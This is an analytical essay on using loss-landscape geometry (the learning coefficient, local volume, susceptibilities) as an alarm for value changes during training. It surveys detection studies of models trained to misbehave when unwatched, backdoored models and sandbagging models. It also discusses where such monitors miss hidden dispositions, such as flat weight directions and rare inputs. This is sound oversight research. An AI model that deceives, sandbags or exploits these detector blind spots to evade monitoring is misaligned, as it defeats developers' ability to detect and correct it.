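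Suppose ordinary learning also raises λ by 1 per checkpoint, and the developers make the latest checkpoint their new trusted one after each investigation. Over 1,000 checkpoints, a threshold of 17 would lead to roughly 59 investigations. If the model's values changed in the period before one of them, the developers would find only new skills in the other 58. Raising the threshold to 100 would reduce the number of investigations to about 10, but a change in values that moved λ by 40 would no longer trigger an investigation by itself.

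Replacing the trusted checkpoint is also risky. If investigators miss a change in values, that change becomes part of the new baseline, and later comparisons will measure only what has happened since. The developers could also keep the original checkpoint, but late in training λ may differ from its value at that checkpoint by hundreds for ordinary reasons.

Changes in λ can also cancel out. If new machinery raises λ by 40 while simplifying older machinery lowers it by 40, the distance from the trusted checkpoint is zero. Hoogland and colleagues used a second method that tracks a model's outputs through training instead of the loss landscape. A distance based on outputs can't cancel in quite the same way, but it only covers the inputs that the developers include.

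The definition of a value-relevant change has the same problem. If the tolerance is 0.05 and a model's chance of breaking a rule rises by 0.001 per checkpoint, no change between neighbouring checkpoints counts as value-relevant, yet after 400 checkpoints the model breaks the rule 40% of the time. So however developers measure geometry, they should also compare the model's behaviour with that of an old checkpoint.

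### Does a slow change leave time to notice?

Some researchers think gradual changes are less dangerous than sudden ones. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* adopts the working hypothesis that networks learn enough in sudden transitions to make those transitions a good focus for research. In a comment on the agenda, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, argued that this understated the case for studying transitions. Between transitions, he wrote, things change slowly enough that observers have "plenty of heads-up" and can extrapolate where the behaviour is going. On his argument, sudden transitions most need detecting because extrapolation fails there.

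If Wentworth is right, an alarm that misses gradual changes isn't so bad, because people can find those changes by other means. The argument seems sound for behaviour that people already test. If a refusal rate fell from 99% to 60% over a hundred checkpoints, people would see the decline on a chart long before the rate reached 60%.

But a gradual change is easier to catch only if someone is measuring the quantity that changes. The supply-ordering model might become a little more willing to use unapproved suppliers at every checkpoint. If no test includes a cheap unapproved supplier, testing more checkpoints won't help the developers notice.

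A gradual change inside the network can also lead to a sudden change in behaviour. In the same discussion, Mikhail Samin suggested that training may slowly assemble an algorithm that has little influence on the output until it is nearly correct. Small improvements then start to help, and the algorithm takes over quickly. Murfet found this plausible and replied that the training and test losses lag behind transitions. He said λ had seemed to respond earlier in a small experimental model, but he didn't know whether this would be early enough to detect the structure as it began to form.

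Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the changes that matter would be sudden. Commenting on *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, by Järviniemi (2024), he said he had little familiarity with the field, but he expected the behaviours people really care about to be spread over a large fraction of a network's weights. He thought training would produce them either without anything like a transition or through a huge number of tiny transitions of different sizes that average out into something messier.

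A gradual change could fail to trigger an alarm even if each step is abrupt. Suppose a disposition consists of 1,000 small habits, and acquiring each one raises λ by 0.1. If the model acquires one habit per checkpoint, λ rises smoothly by 100 over 1,000 checkpoints, but no single jump would be visible with a noise level of 4.

Järviniemi replied that most transitions probably take relatively few training steps. Greenblatt's impression was that all the known ones take a fairly large share of training, perhaps more than 5%, measured on a logarithmic scale. These views are closer than they sound, because the same share of a logarithmic scale can cover few steps or many. In a run of a million steps, 5% of the scale is a doubling of the step count, which could be the 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 2,000 or the whole second half of the run.

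### Why some changes are abrupt

Greenblatt also offered a simpler explanation for the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found. Some abilities require several components to work together, so the loss stays level while the components are poor and drops once they are good enough to be useful. The language model's ability to continue repeated sequences is a likely example, because it depends on components that look back at the previous word.

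A toy calculation shows the effect. Suppose a response has strength ab and training pushes it towards 1, with loss (1 − ab)². Both weights start at 0.01. While both are tiny, increasing either one barely strengthens the response. Under idealised training with very small steps, the strength takes about 61% as long to reach 0.1 as it does to reach 0.9, because it rises quickly after the slow start. If the response instead depends on a single weight c, with loss (1 − c)², that figure is only about 5%, because the strength changes fastest at the start.

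If this explanation is right, abrupt changes will tend to be those that build something out of several new parts, and a change of values may not need any new parts. Nadaf's experiments suggested that a model can already contain a reckless character, and that a push in one direction is enough to bring it out. Such a change could begin immediately, without a plateau, and grow steadily. This is only an inference from a toy calculation and one study of fine-tuning, but it suggests that changes in values may be harder to date than the changes in skill on which researchers have tested λ.

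Murfet thinks transitions probably come in all sizes. Replying to a sceptical comment on the announcement of Timaeus, he said he expected researchers to find the large ones first, because they change how the whole network computes. He also said the approach might fail if there are a few large transitions that are easy to see without new theory, then a wide gap, with everything that matters for alignment among transitions too small to be practical to study. According to the announcement, the strongest criticism of the agenda is that nobody yet knows how common transitions are or whether they are a good target for alignment. It adds that some transitions may be invisible to naive probes.

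In his exchange with Greenblatt, Murfet also cited evidence for λ. In mid-2023 he had predicted from the free energy formula that λ would fall during some stages of training while the loss stayed roughly constant. Hoogland and colleagues later found one such stage in the language model and two, LR3 and LR4, in the regression model, so λ can reveal a slow change that the loss curve doesn't make obvious. The rule could mark where these stages began and ended because λ levelled off between stages.

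Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, questioned the focus on transitions for a different reason. In a later review of the agenda, she argued that singular learning theory might explain how networks generalise whether or not they learn in sudden steps, and that this would be important enough on its own. That is a reason to pursue the theory even if most change is gradual, but an alarm that depends on sudden steps would still miss gradual change.

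### A test in a toy model

In 2026, a researcher tested whether λ tracks the formation of structure in a much simpler network, and posted the results on a forum. The network must compress several input features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. It can store more than two features by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. Because most features are zero in most examples, the overlap often does little harm to the reconstruction.

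The transition was a jump from about 1.81 to 2.00 in the effective rank of the weight matrix, which is roughly the number of dimensions the network uses. The researcher trained the network from 20 random starting points with the same settings, and only about a quarter of the runs showed a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, λ was consistently higher in the middle of the jump than at random points in the same run.

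So λ responded when there was a clean transition. But the researcher also varied sparsity, the share of features that are zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps exactly two features, with no superposition and no transition, yet λ drifted about three times as far as it did at the usual sparsity of 0.7. A rule based on accumulated distance, with a threshold low enough to trigger at 0.7, would also have triggered at 0.3, where there was no transition.

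A warning based on λ would also have come late. The network began to represent individual features at around step 700, but the measurable effect on λ coincided with the jump in rank, which came later. Murfet remarked that λ seemed to respond early in the same kind of toy model, but he was comparing it with the training and test losses. λ could well move before the loss does and still move long after the first features appear.

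The researcher concluded that these results falsify the claim that drift in λ tracks the formation of circuits (groups of weights that together carry out a function). That conclusion is too strong for a small study by one person, of one tiny network and one kind of transition. With 20 runs, an observed share of one quarter is compatible with a true share from about 9% to 49%, and the positive result comes from only about five runs.

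The two sparsity levels aren't fully comparable, either. Each feature is active in 70% of examples at a sparsity of 0.3, compared with 30% at a sparsity of 0.7. By the formula nβ·p·d, a structure that matters 2.3 times as often could move the estimate 2.3 times as far. This might explain much of the threefold difference without implying that λ is unrelated to structure. The alarm would be no more useful, however, because developers still couldn't tell from the size of the larger drift whether a transition had occurred.

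The researcher recommends using λ to confirm what other measurements suggest, such as the effective rank or the strength of each feature, and repeating experiments from several starting points. Both are practical in a toy model. Developers of a large model would first have to know which other measurements to track, and they usually can't afford to train it 20 times.

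## Tests of geometry as a detector of misaligned models

To test whether geometry can reveal a model's values, researchers need models whose dispositions they already know. Several groups have trained such models, for example to misbehave when nobody is watching, and then tried to detect them. No published study appears to have measured λ itself on these models. *Patterning* (2026), which builds on singular learning theory, leaves open whether goals like power-seeking correspond to structures that susceptibilities can detect. The evidence so far comes from measurements related to λ, chiefly local volume.

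### Local volume

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate a trained network's local volume, which is the size of the region of weights around it in which behaviour on a given dataset stays similar. They compare behaviour using the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart, and they usually set the cutoff at an average divergence of 0.01. They measure the region's size as the chance that a network's randomly chosen starting weights would fall inside it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put this chance at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

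To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose choose a random direction, move the weights that way until the divergence reaches the cutoff, and record the distance. They repeat this for many directions and combine the distances. In a space with millions of dimensions, almost all of the volume comes from the directions with the longest distances, which random sampling rarely picks, so the estimate is nearly always too low. Favouring directions that look flat helps, but they say it is still unclear how close the estimate gets to the true volume.

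One main difference between local volume and λ is that λ describes how fast the volume shrinks as the cutoff approaches zero, while local volume is the volume at one finite cutoff. The losses a² and 100a² therefore have the same λ but different local volumes.

The other difference is that local volume depends on similar behaviour instead of low loss. When the model in the earlier example swapped its refusal rates for two requests, its average loss stayed the same, but the KL divergence between the two versions is about 0.36, so neither lies in the other's neighbourhood. The two neighbourhoods could still be the same size, in which case an alarm that tracked only size would miss the swap. Local volume also depends on the choice of data, as λ does. For the scoring model that turned against bystanders, local volume is the same before and after the change.

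Local volume may also be a poor measure of degeneracy. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff ε, the volume for Pythia 31M shrank roughly as ε^(n/2), where n is the number of weights. A regular model has that exponent, but estimates of λ for real networks are lower than n/2. They suspect that the KL divergence or the weighting by starting weights hides the degeneracy. So λ might detect something that local volume misses.

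### Networks that fit the data but generalise badly

The best evidence for local volume comes from an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose trained one version normally and "poisoned" another by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both versions reached a low loss on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one did worse on new images.

By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, both on test images and on clean training images. The two networks behaved indistinguishably on the clean training images, so measuring volume there detected a difference that behaviour on those images couldn't show. The measurement didn't use any poisoned data.

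This supports the idea that shared weights can make a change on some inputs detectable from others. But the poisoned network generalised worse across ordinary images, which is a change in competence and a much broader one than a new disposition on a few rare inputs.

For roughly the first 30,000 steps, the poisoned network had the larger local volume, apparently because the extra training goal slowed its learning. A detector that treated a small volume as a warning sign would have flagged the wrong network during that period.

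### Models that misbehave when unwatched

In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) built a benchmark that comes closer to testing for a change in values. They fine-tuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Half the copies always behave well, while the rest pursue money, reward or their own survival, but only when they are unlikely to be caught. One, for example, sells data from people's homes unless the scenario mentions that someone monitors data access.

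Matching each good model with each bad one gives 324 pairs. The detector has to identify the bad model in each pair, using only prompts on which both models choose the same action. A geometric alarm is meant for this situation, where the models give the same answers to the measured prompts but their dispositions differ elsewhere.

The best method added random noise to the models' activations, the internal signals they compute for each input. The noise made the bad models more likely to choose harmful actions but hardly changed the good ones. This difference identified the bad model in 98% of pairs, compared with 64% for comparing how confident the models were in their answers and 50% for guessing.

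Later in 2025, EleutherAI, the research group behind local volume, tried it on the same benchmark. The method resembles the successful one but adds noise to the weights. EleutherAI expected misaligned models to be more fragile, since strategising might depend on computations that are easier to disrupt. But the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones on average, and the measurement separated the two groups poorly, whether more change or less change counted as a sign of misalignment.

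EleutherAI tried to explain the discrepancy by measuring both kinds of noise by KL divergence and restricting the weight noise to the layer where activation noise had worked, but the results still differed. One remaining difference is the size of the disturbance. In EleutherAI's replication, activation noise separated the models only when it was large, whereas the local-volume measurement used a small change in behaviour, such as a divergence of 0.01. That change may have been too small to reveal a hidden disposition.

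Another of Clymer and colleagues' methods measures a slope in the landscape of a different loss. They briefly fine-tuned both models in each pair to misbehave and guessed that the one that learned faster was the misaligned one. This was right for 90% of pairs when they trained a small add-on to one layer, but for only 63% when they trained all the weights. They also chose the number of training steps after seeing which choice worked best, so the 90% may overstate the method's accuracy. Still, the result suggests that geometry can be informative if the loss concerns the suspected behaviour.

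The benchmark is easier than real detection in one important respect, because it provides a matching model that is known to be good, which a developer doesn't normally have. Clymer and colleagues also warn that models trained to fake good behaviour may differ from models that start faking it on their own.

### Flagging unusual answers

EleutherAI also tested whether local volume could identify individual answers that a model had produced in an unusual way. The test used "quirky" models, which Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. These models answer correctly when a prompt contains a name from one group, such as Alice, and follow a faulty rule when it contains a name from another group, such as Bob. The detector first receives easy questions with names from Alice's group, then has to flag the prompts with names from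 Bob's group among harder questions with new names.

The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. If three anomalous examples score 9, 6 and 2, and two normal ones score 5 and 3, the anomalous example scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give normal examples higher suspicion scores than anomalous ones.

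| What the detector treats as suspicious | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| A small local volume for the example | 0.380 |
| An unusual pattern of distances in weight space | 0.572 |
| Unusual activations (best method) | 0.762 |

For the second row, EleutherAI moved the weights along a fixed set of random directions and recorded how far they had to move in each direction to change the model's answer by a set amount. It then compared this list of distances with the lists for trusted examples. The average of 0.380 covers eight datasets while the other two averages cover ten, so they aren't exactly comparable, but it differs from the activation score by a large margin.

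Reversing the sign of the first detector's scores would raise its AUROC to 0.620, but this is still worse than using activations, and a developer would have to know in advance to reverse it. One possible reason the sign is wrong is that a faulty rule can be simpler than the correct one. An answer from a crude shortcut might survive more disturbance to the weights than one that takes careful calculation, in which case fragility is a poor way to identify suspicious answers.

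The activation methods weren't dependable either. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and detection was close to chance on several tasks.

After these results, EleutherAI said it was more pessimistic about local volume and didn't plan to continue the work. It had already struggled to use the measure to predict how networks learn. In its experiments on inductive bias, networks with two different types of neuron had similar local volumes, but networks with one type more often generalised after memorising their training data.

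### Models with hidden triggers

A model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase or feature. Such models are useful for testing detectors because researchers know what the hidden behaviour is. Researchers can test whether the backdoor changes the loss landscape even on data that doesn't contain the trigger.

Studies disagree about whether models with hidden triggers sit in sharper or flatter parts of the loss landscape than clean models. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) found that image models with triggers sit in sharper minima, even when the curvature is computed on clean training data. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) made the same claim using training samples. But *BackdoorBench* (2024), which compares many kinds of trigger, found that most models with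 triggers sit at relatively flat points for clean samples. For language models, *CLIBE* (2024) found a flatter landscape around ten models with triggers than around ten without, after nudging the weights in a targeted way. A developer who measured the curvature of an unfamiliar model would therefore not know whether to worry about a high value or a low one.

Curvature may be more useful for checking a specific suspicion. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 models with hidden triggers, ranging in size from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Analyzing the weights helped them tell planted triggers from other phrases that happen to break a model's safeguards. But this analysis needs candidate phrases, and they report that no method reliably found every trigger.

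*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports the test closest to measuring λ. The test uses the same kind of noisy walk around the trained weights that researchers use to estimate λ, but it records how the loss on each example rises and falls during the walk instead of averaging the loss over all examples. If two examples rely on the same mechanisms in the model, their losses should tend to rise and fall together, so an input whose loss doesn't move with the losses on trusted examples is suspicious.

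Averaging discards information about whether the losses on different inputs move together. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss on trusted examples is a². If its loss on a new input is also a², the two losses move together perfectly. If its loss on the new input is b², they move independently because different weights control them. λ on the trusted examples is 1/2 in both cases.

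The method worked very well on language models with hidden triggers. One model misbehaved whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Keenan and colleagues achieved an AUROC of 0.982 on this model, against 0.761 for the best activation-based method they compared. On a model trained to disguise its activations, their AUROC was 1.000, against 0.910. Hidden behaviour can therefore leave a clear trace near the trained weights.

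This success doesn't carry over directly to a geometric alarm, because the method flags inputs rather than models. The detector has to receive an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, whereas an alarm is supposed to work without one. To explain their results, Keenan and colleagues argue that hidden mechanisms must lie mostly in directions that are flat for the trusted loss, since a mechanism that used the steep directions would damage normal performance and get noticed. If they are right, an alarm that uses trusted data alone is least sensitive in the directions where the hidden behaviour lies. Nadaf found steep misalignment directions, but computed the loss on the relevant behaviours, so the two findings are compatible.

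### Why local volume did poorly

One explanation is that the measurements used the wrong data. For example, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) compared fine-tuning on insecure computer code, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, with fine-tuning on secure code. The landscape was about equally wide along both fine-tuning directions when measured on a test of general knowledge, and a difference appeared only on safety data.

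A model's response to noise in its weights can depend on the prompt. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested models that were prompted either normally or to sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Each comparison used the same weights for both prompts. Adding noise barely improved normal performance, but it often disrupted the sandbagging, in one case raising accuracy about tenfold. A simple classifier based on the size of the improvement was right 96.2% of the time.

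Bad data can't fully explain the result on the role-play benchmark, though, because activation noise separated the models there. The models' responses to those prompts therefore contained evidence that local volume missed. A second possible explanation is that a single number loses too much information by averaging. Local volume counts any change in the answers, whether towards harm or not, whereas Tice and colleagues counted only improvements and Clymer and colleagues counted only shifts towards harmful actions. But EleutherAI still saw a difference between the two kinds of noise when it measured both by KL divergence, so the choice of output can't fully explain the result either.

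Where the noise is added probably matters too. Activation noise disturbs a few thousand signals the model is using at that moment, whereas weight noise is spread over millions or billions of weights, and most of it may miss the few that support the disposition. A real difference could also have gone undetected because local volume is hard to estimate.

The third explanation, that a disposition leaves no geometric trace, fits these experiments least well, because Keenan and colleagues found a trace of hidden triggers using weight noise alone. Other dispositions may still leave no trace, and weight noise has a mixed record even when researchers know what to look for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found weight noise unreliable on models trained to sandbag, with much weaker effects than on models prompted to sandbag. The method also couldn't distinguish sandbagging from an unintentional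 failure to show the model's full ability.

### Finished models and checkpoints of one run

Nearly all of these tests compare finished models, but an alarm compares checkpoints from the same run. Comparing checkpoints is easier in some ways because the previous checkpoint serves as a baseline, whereas finished models can differ because of their training data and random starting points.

Suppose that λ varies between finished models with a standard deviation of 30 for reasons unrelated to values, and that misalignment adds 10. A detector that compared models by their λ would have an AUROC of only about 0.59. Now suppose that λ rises by 10 between two checkpoints of one run, and that each estimate of λ has a standard deviation of 4. If four estimates were averaged at each checkpoint, the rise would be about 3.5 times its standard error. An alarm based on changes between checkpoints can also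 flag both rises and falls, so its designers don't need to know which one misalignment causes. The conflicting results on hidden triggers are therefore a smaller problem for such an alarm than for a detector that compares finished models.

The alarm's task is harder in other ways. Ordinary learning also changes the measurement; for Pythia 31M, the local volume fell throughout training. Two neighbouring checkpoints may also differ by only a small part of the planted disposition, while a finished aligned model and a finished misaligned model differ by all of it. If a measurement can't separate the finished models even when they share a starting point, as the copies of LLaMA-13B did, an alarm may have little to detect during training.

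There is some evidence from within a single run that geometry could give early warning of misalignment. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that when fine-tuning made a model misaligned, the steepness of the loss peaked well before the model's behaviour shifted. But, as with the spikes in λ in the mouse experiments, developers would need to know how often such peaks occur without a change in values.

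The role-play benchmark would allow a more direct test. Researchers could fine-tune some copies of a model towards good dispositions and others towards bad ones, estimate λ at every checkpoint on prompts that both groups answer alike, and count how often λ changes differently in the two groups.

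## What evaluation data would have to cover

To detect the supply-ordering model's new willingness to use unapproved suppliers, its developers need data that include orders for which an unapproved supplier is the cheapest. These orders must make up a large enough share of the data to change the estimate of λ. Because λ describes a loss, the developers also need a way to score the model's answers.

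### How many samples include a rare situation

If a situation makes up a share p of all inputs, a random input is something else with probability 1 − p. The probability that N independent samples all miss the situation is

(1 − p)^N

When p is small, this is close to e^(−pN). To have a 95% chance of including at least one example, the developers need it to be at most 0.05. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so they need

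N ≈ 3/p

Evaluation data would need about 300 samples to cover a situation that occurs in one input in a hundred, and about three million to cover one that occurs in one input in a million.

The same formula limits what developers can conclude from an unsuccessful search. If they look through a million inputs and find no example, they can be 95% confident only that the situation occurs in fewer than about three in a million inputs. If the released model answers a billion requests a day, the situation could still come up about 3,000 times a day.

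The number of samples needed grows slowly with the number of situations to cover, but in proportion to how rare each one is. If each situation has a share of one in a million, the developers need about three million samples for a 95% chance of including a particular one, and about ten million for the same chance of including all of 1,000 different ones. If each situation were ten times rarer, they would need ten times as many samples.

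These figures assume independent samples. Three million words from 3,000 documents may amount to only 3,000 samples if the subject of the whole document is what matters. The samples also have to come from a source that contains the situation. Old web pages contain no examples of a model using software newer than the pages, so p is zero and no value of N is large enough.

### Giving rare situations enough weight

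One relevant example among three million has almost no effect on the estimate of λ. With nβ = 1,000, the earlier rule nβ·p·d implies that changing the average excess loss on that example by 1 would move the estimate by about 0.0003. The difference between two estimates had a standard deviation of 5, which is 15,000 times as large.

The sampler probably wouldn't draw the example. If it takes 1,000 steps with 32 examples in each batch, it draws 32,000 examples, so its chance of drawing that one is about 1%.

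Rare situations therefore need their own measurement data. If the developers collect many orders with a cheap unapproved supplier and estimate λ on those alone, p rises to 1. To find 1,000 natural examples of a one-in-a-million situation, they would have to search about a billion inputs, so they would probably write or generate most of the examples.

Each new dataset also needs its own estimate at every checkpoint. A single estimate took Urdshals and colleagues about three and a half hours on one graphics processor for the largest Pythia model they measured. At that rate, 1,000 datasets and 100 checkpoints would take 350,000 processor-hours, or about 40 years on one processor and two weeks on 1,000.

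More measurements also mean more false alarms. The earlier rule, with a threshold of 17, had about a 0.3% chance of a false alarm in each comparison. With K independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^K. The table gives this chance and the higher threshold that would bring it back to 0.3%.

| Datasets (K) | Processor hours per checkpoint | Chance of a false alarm at threshold 17 | Threshold for a 0.3% chance overall |
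|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.3% | 17 |
| 10 | 35 | 3% | 21 |
| 100 | 350 | 24% | 24 |
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 93% | 27 |

The threshold rises slowly as the number of datasets grows, because very large errors are extremely rare if the noise follows a bell curve. With 1,000 datasets, the developers would need about two and a half times as many estimates per dataset to detect a change as small as before. Real noise may produce large errors more often, which would raise the threshold further.

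Ordinary learning is probably a bigger problem than noise. When a model gets better at arithmetic or at reading invoices, λ may change on hundreds of the datasets, and a threshold based on noise alone would not filter out those changes.

### Inputs with no right answer

In ordinary text, the next word serves as the target for computing the loss, but an invented test case, such as an order from an unapproved supplier, has no built-in target. The developers could write the answer they want, for example a refusal to place the order, and compute the loss on that. This takes work, and they may disagree about what the model should do. It also makes measuring the geometry less necessary, because the loss on the desired answer will rise if the model stops giving it.

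The alternative is to measure how far the model's predictions move from the checkpoint's own predictions when its weights change. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) does this with the KL divergence. The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, as the theory requires. It also needs no labels. For long answers, developers could have the checkpoint write several answers and treat those as the correct ones. On average, the resulting loss differs from the divergence only by a constant, which doesn't affect the shape of the landscape.

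But this kind of loss doesn't measure whether the checkpoint's answers are good or whether they match an earlier checkpoint's. For example, the scoring model that turned against bystanders has the score a·x₁ + b·x₂, where b moves from 1 to −1. Suppose the measurement data now includes plenty of options that affect bystanders, so that x₁ and x₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| | b = 1 | b = −1 |
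|---|---|---|
| Loss if the right score is x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 4 |
| Average squared distance from the checkpoint's own scores | 0 | 0 |
| Curvature of that distance along a and b | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| λ for that distance | 1 | 1 |

The evaluation data contain the relevant situations and give them full weight, but the geometry is the same before and after the reversal in the model's values. Each checkpoint is at its own minimum, and the loss has the same shape around both minima.

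Comparing the two checkpoints' outputs would reveal the reversal, since their scores differ by 2x₂, whose square averages 4. This comparison doesn't require correct answers either. But because it tests behaviour, it would also flag harmless changes in wording. Measuring geometry could still detect a change that this comparison would miss if the later model produced the same answers through a different mechanism, because different weights would then affect its outputs.

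Ji and colleagues' results also suggest what this kind of geometry can detect. They studied how Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, completes nested brackets. They identified 26 of its 144 components as parts of a bracket-matching mechanism, without using geometry. They then measured the geometry of every component at 154 checkpoints and compared it with the effect of deleting that component.

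Ji and colleagues found that when a component's effect changed between neighbouring checkpoints, the total curvature of its landscape tended to change too (median correlation 0.51), though much of this was a trend across the whole model. They also counted the directions in which changing a component's weights noticeably affects the predictions, which is closer to what λ measures. For the 26 components in the mechanism, changes in this count were almost uncorrelated with changes in the component's effect (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more influential along directions that already affected the predictions. So if a model came to rely more heavily on an existing mechanism for predicting what harms people, λ might hardly change.

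They also found that the match depended on the data. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between a component's estimated λ and its effect was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on natural text with brackets. They hadn't identified the mechanism on natural text, where the model may use other components. A detector that works on artificial test inputs may do much worse on the inputs users send.

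### Measuring λ on chosen data

Despite these problems, measuring on chosen data can reveal structure that is hidden when measuring on ordinary text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced the data-refined LLC, which is defined in the same way as λ but uses the loss on a chosen distribution that may differ from the training distribution. The sampler takes its steps and computes its average loss on the chosen data. Researchers can also combine the data-refined LLC with the earlier kind of refined LLC, which covers one component at a time.

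Wang and colleagues applied this to the attention heads of the small language model in which Hoogland and colleagues found stages. They correctly predicted that heads that continue repeated sequences would have a higher LLC on code than on general text, because code often repeats variable names. They also correctly predicted the opposite for heads specialised in word combinations that are uncommon in code.

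Wang and colleagues' most useful result for an alarm comes from comparing two heads that continue repeated sequences. At the end of training, the heads had nearly identical LLCs on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. The researchers then deleted each head in turn and looked at the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these passages contained more punctuation and special characters. A developer who measured LLCs only on general text would have had no reason to think that the heads did different jobs. But this compares two parts of one model and doesn't test whether data chosen for the purpose would reveal a change between checkpoints.

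The method also worsens an existing problem, because training gives no reason to expect the checkpoint to be at a minimum of the loss on data chosen to differ from the training data. In the scoring model, if the right score is x₁ + x₂, the loss at b = −1 falls steeply towards b = 1. The sampler could easily reach lower losses in that direction and return a negative estimate.

### Susceptibilities

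Running the sampler separately on 1,000 datasets is wasteful if developers only want to know which datasets deserve attention. Susceptibilities offer a cheaper first look. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define them by mixing a little new data into the old. If q is the original distribution and q′ the new one, the mixture is (1 − h)·q + h·q′. Let φ be some property of a component, usually how much the original loss rises when only that component's weights move. The susceptibility is

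χ = (1/nβ) · (rate of change of the average of φ as h increases from 0)

Baker and colleagues prove that this equals

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

Here L and L′ are the losses on the original and new data, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The averages are over the weights the sampler visits when it runs on the original data.

The formula makes sense because, when new data is added, the sampler visits weights with high loss on that data less often. If φ is high at those weights, its average falls. The formula also saves computation, because developers can run the sampler once on ordinary data, record the losses on any number of other inputs, and compute all the covariances afterwards.

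They can do this even for single words in context. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies the method to models that score other models' answers, the susceptibilities of individual examples determine the response to every shift in the data. If one example has a susceptibility of 2 and another has −1, for instance, a dataset made up equally of the two has a susceptibility of 0.5. For models that learn from rewards, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* suggests varying the reward as well as the starting situation. Developers could then ask how each component would respond to a slight penalty for harming bystanders.

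Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on the same 3-million-weight language model. They used text from several sources, including computer code and legal documents, to separate the attention heads that continue repeated sequences from those that store common word combinations. The susceptibilities correlated very little with the model's loss on each word, so they contained information that ordinary testing wouldn't provide.

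In the model's second layer, however, a single pattern accounted for 99.14% of the variation in susceptibilities and the next for 0.39%, so the structure that distinguishes the heads had to come largely from the small remainder. A disposition that affects only a few rare inputs could account for much less of the variation than this structure does.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 words in context and grouped those with similar values, which gave 510 clusters. The clusters often reflect a word's function. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from those that mark italics. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject.

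Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against features from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many simpler signals, only a few of them active at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that two quite different methods find some of the same structure.

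Clusters like these could help developers choose measurement data. If a model handles two inputs in the same way, one may be able to replace the other, so developers could sample from every cluster instead of including every input. But the published clusters mostly concern grammar, punctuation, code and mathematics. One of the smaller ones, for long dashes, contains 60 examples, or one in every 13,000. A situation that occurs once in a million examples would probably have appeared once or not at all, too rarely to form a cluster. Gordon and colleagues also found fewer clusters in larger models, between 241 and 358, and note that nobody has yet demonstrated the method on frontier models.

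### Can susceptibilities point to missing data?

*Patterning* provides the best evidence that they can. In one of its experiments, small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data: checking that the brackets nest correctly, and checking only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The string ")(" would separate the rules because it passes only the second check.

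The researchers computed how giving each training example more weight would affect the λ of each rule. The examples where this effect differed most between the rules were often strings that were almost nested or almost balanced. Retraining with adjusted data changed the proportion of models that learned each rule. So these susceptibilities picked out informative examples even though both rules gave the same answers on all the training data.

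The researchers in this experiment, though, already had models of both kinds to compare. Developers worried about an unknown change of goal could instead compare two checkpoints and write new test inputs resembling the examples whose susceptibilities changed most. This might work if the two goals use shared weights differently, but it would fail if the new goal depended only on weights that don't affect the model's outputs on the existing data.

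To see why, suppose the loss on ordinary data is a², where a is one weight, and a second weight, b, has no effect on it. Let φ be this ordinary loss. For each of three possible new inputs, the table gives the susceptibility and the variance of the loss on that input over the weights the sampler visits.

| Loss on the new input | Susceptibility (nβ = 1,000, γ = 1) | Variance (nβ = 1,000, γ = 1) | Variance (nβ = 30, γ = 300) |
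|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 0 | 0.0000005 | 0.000015 |
| b² | 0.0000005 | 2 | 0.000022 |
| 0 | 0.0000005 | 0 | 0 |

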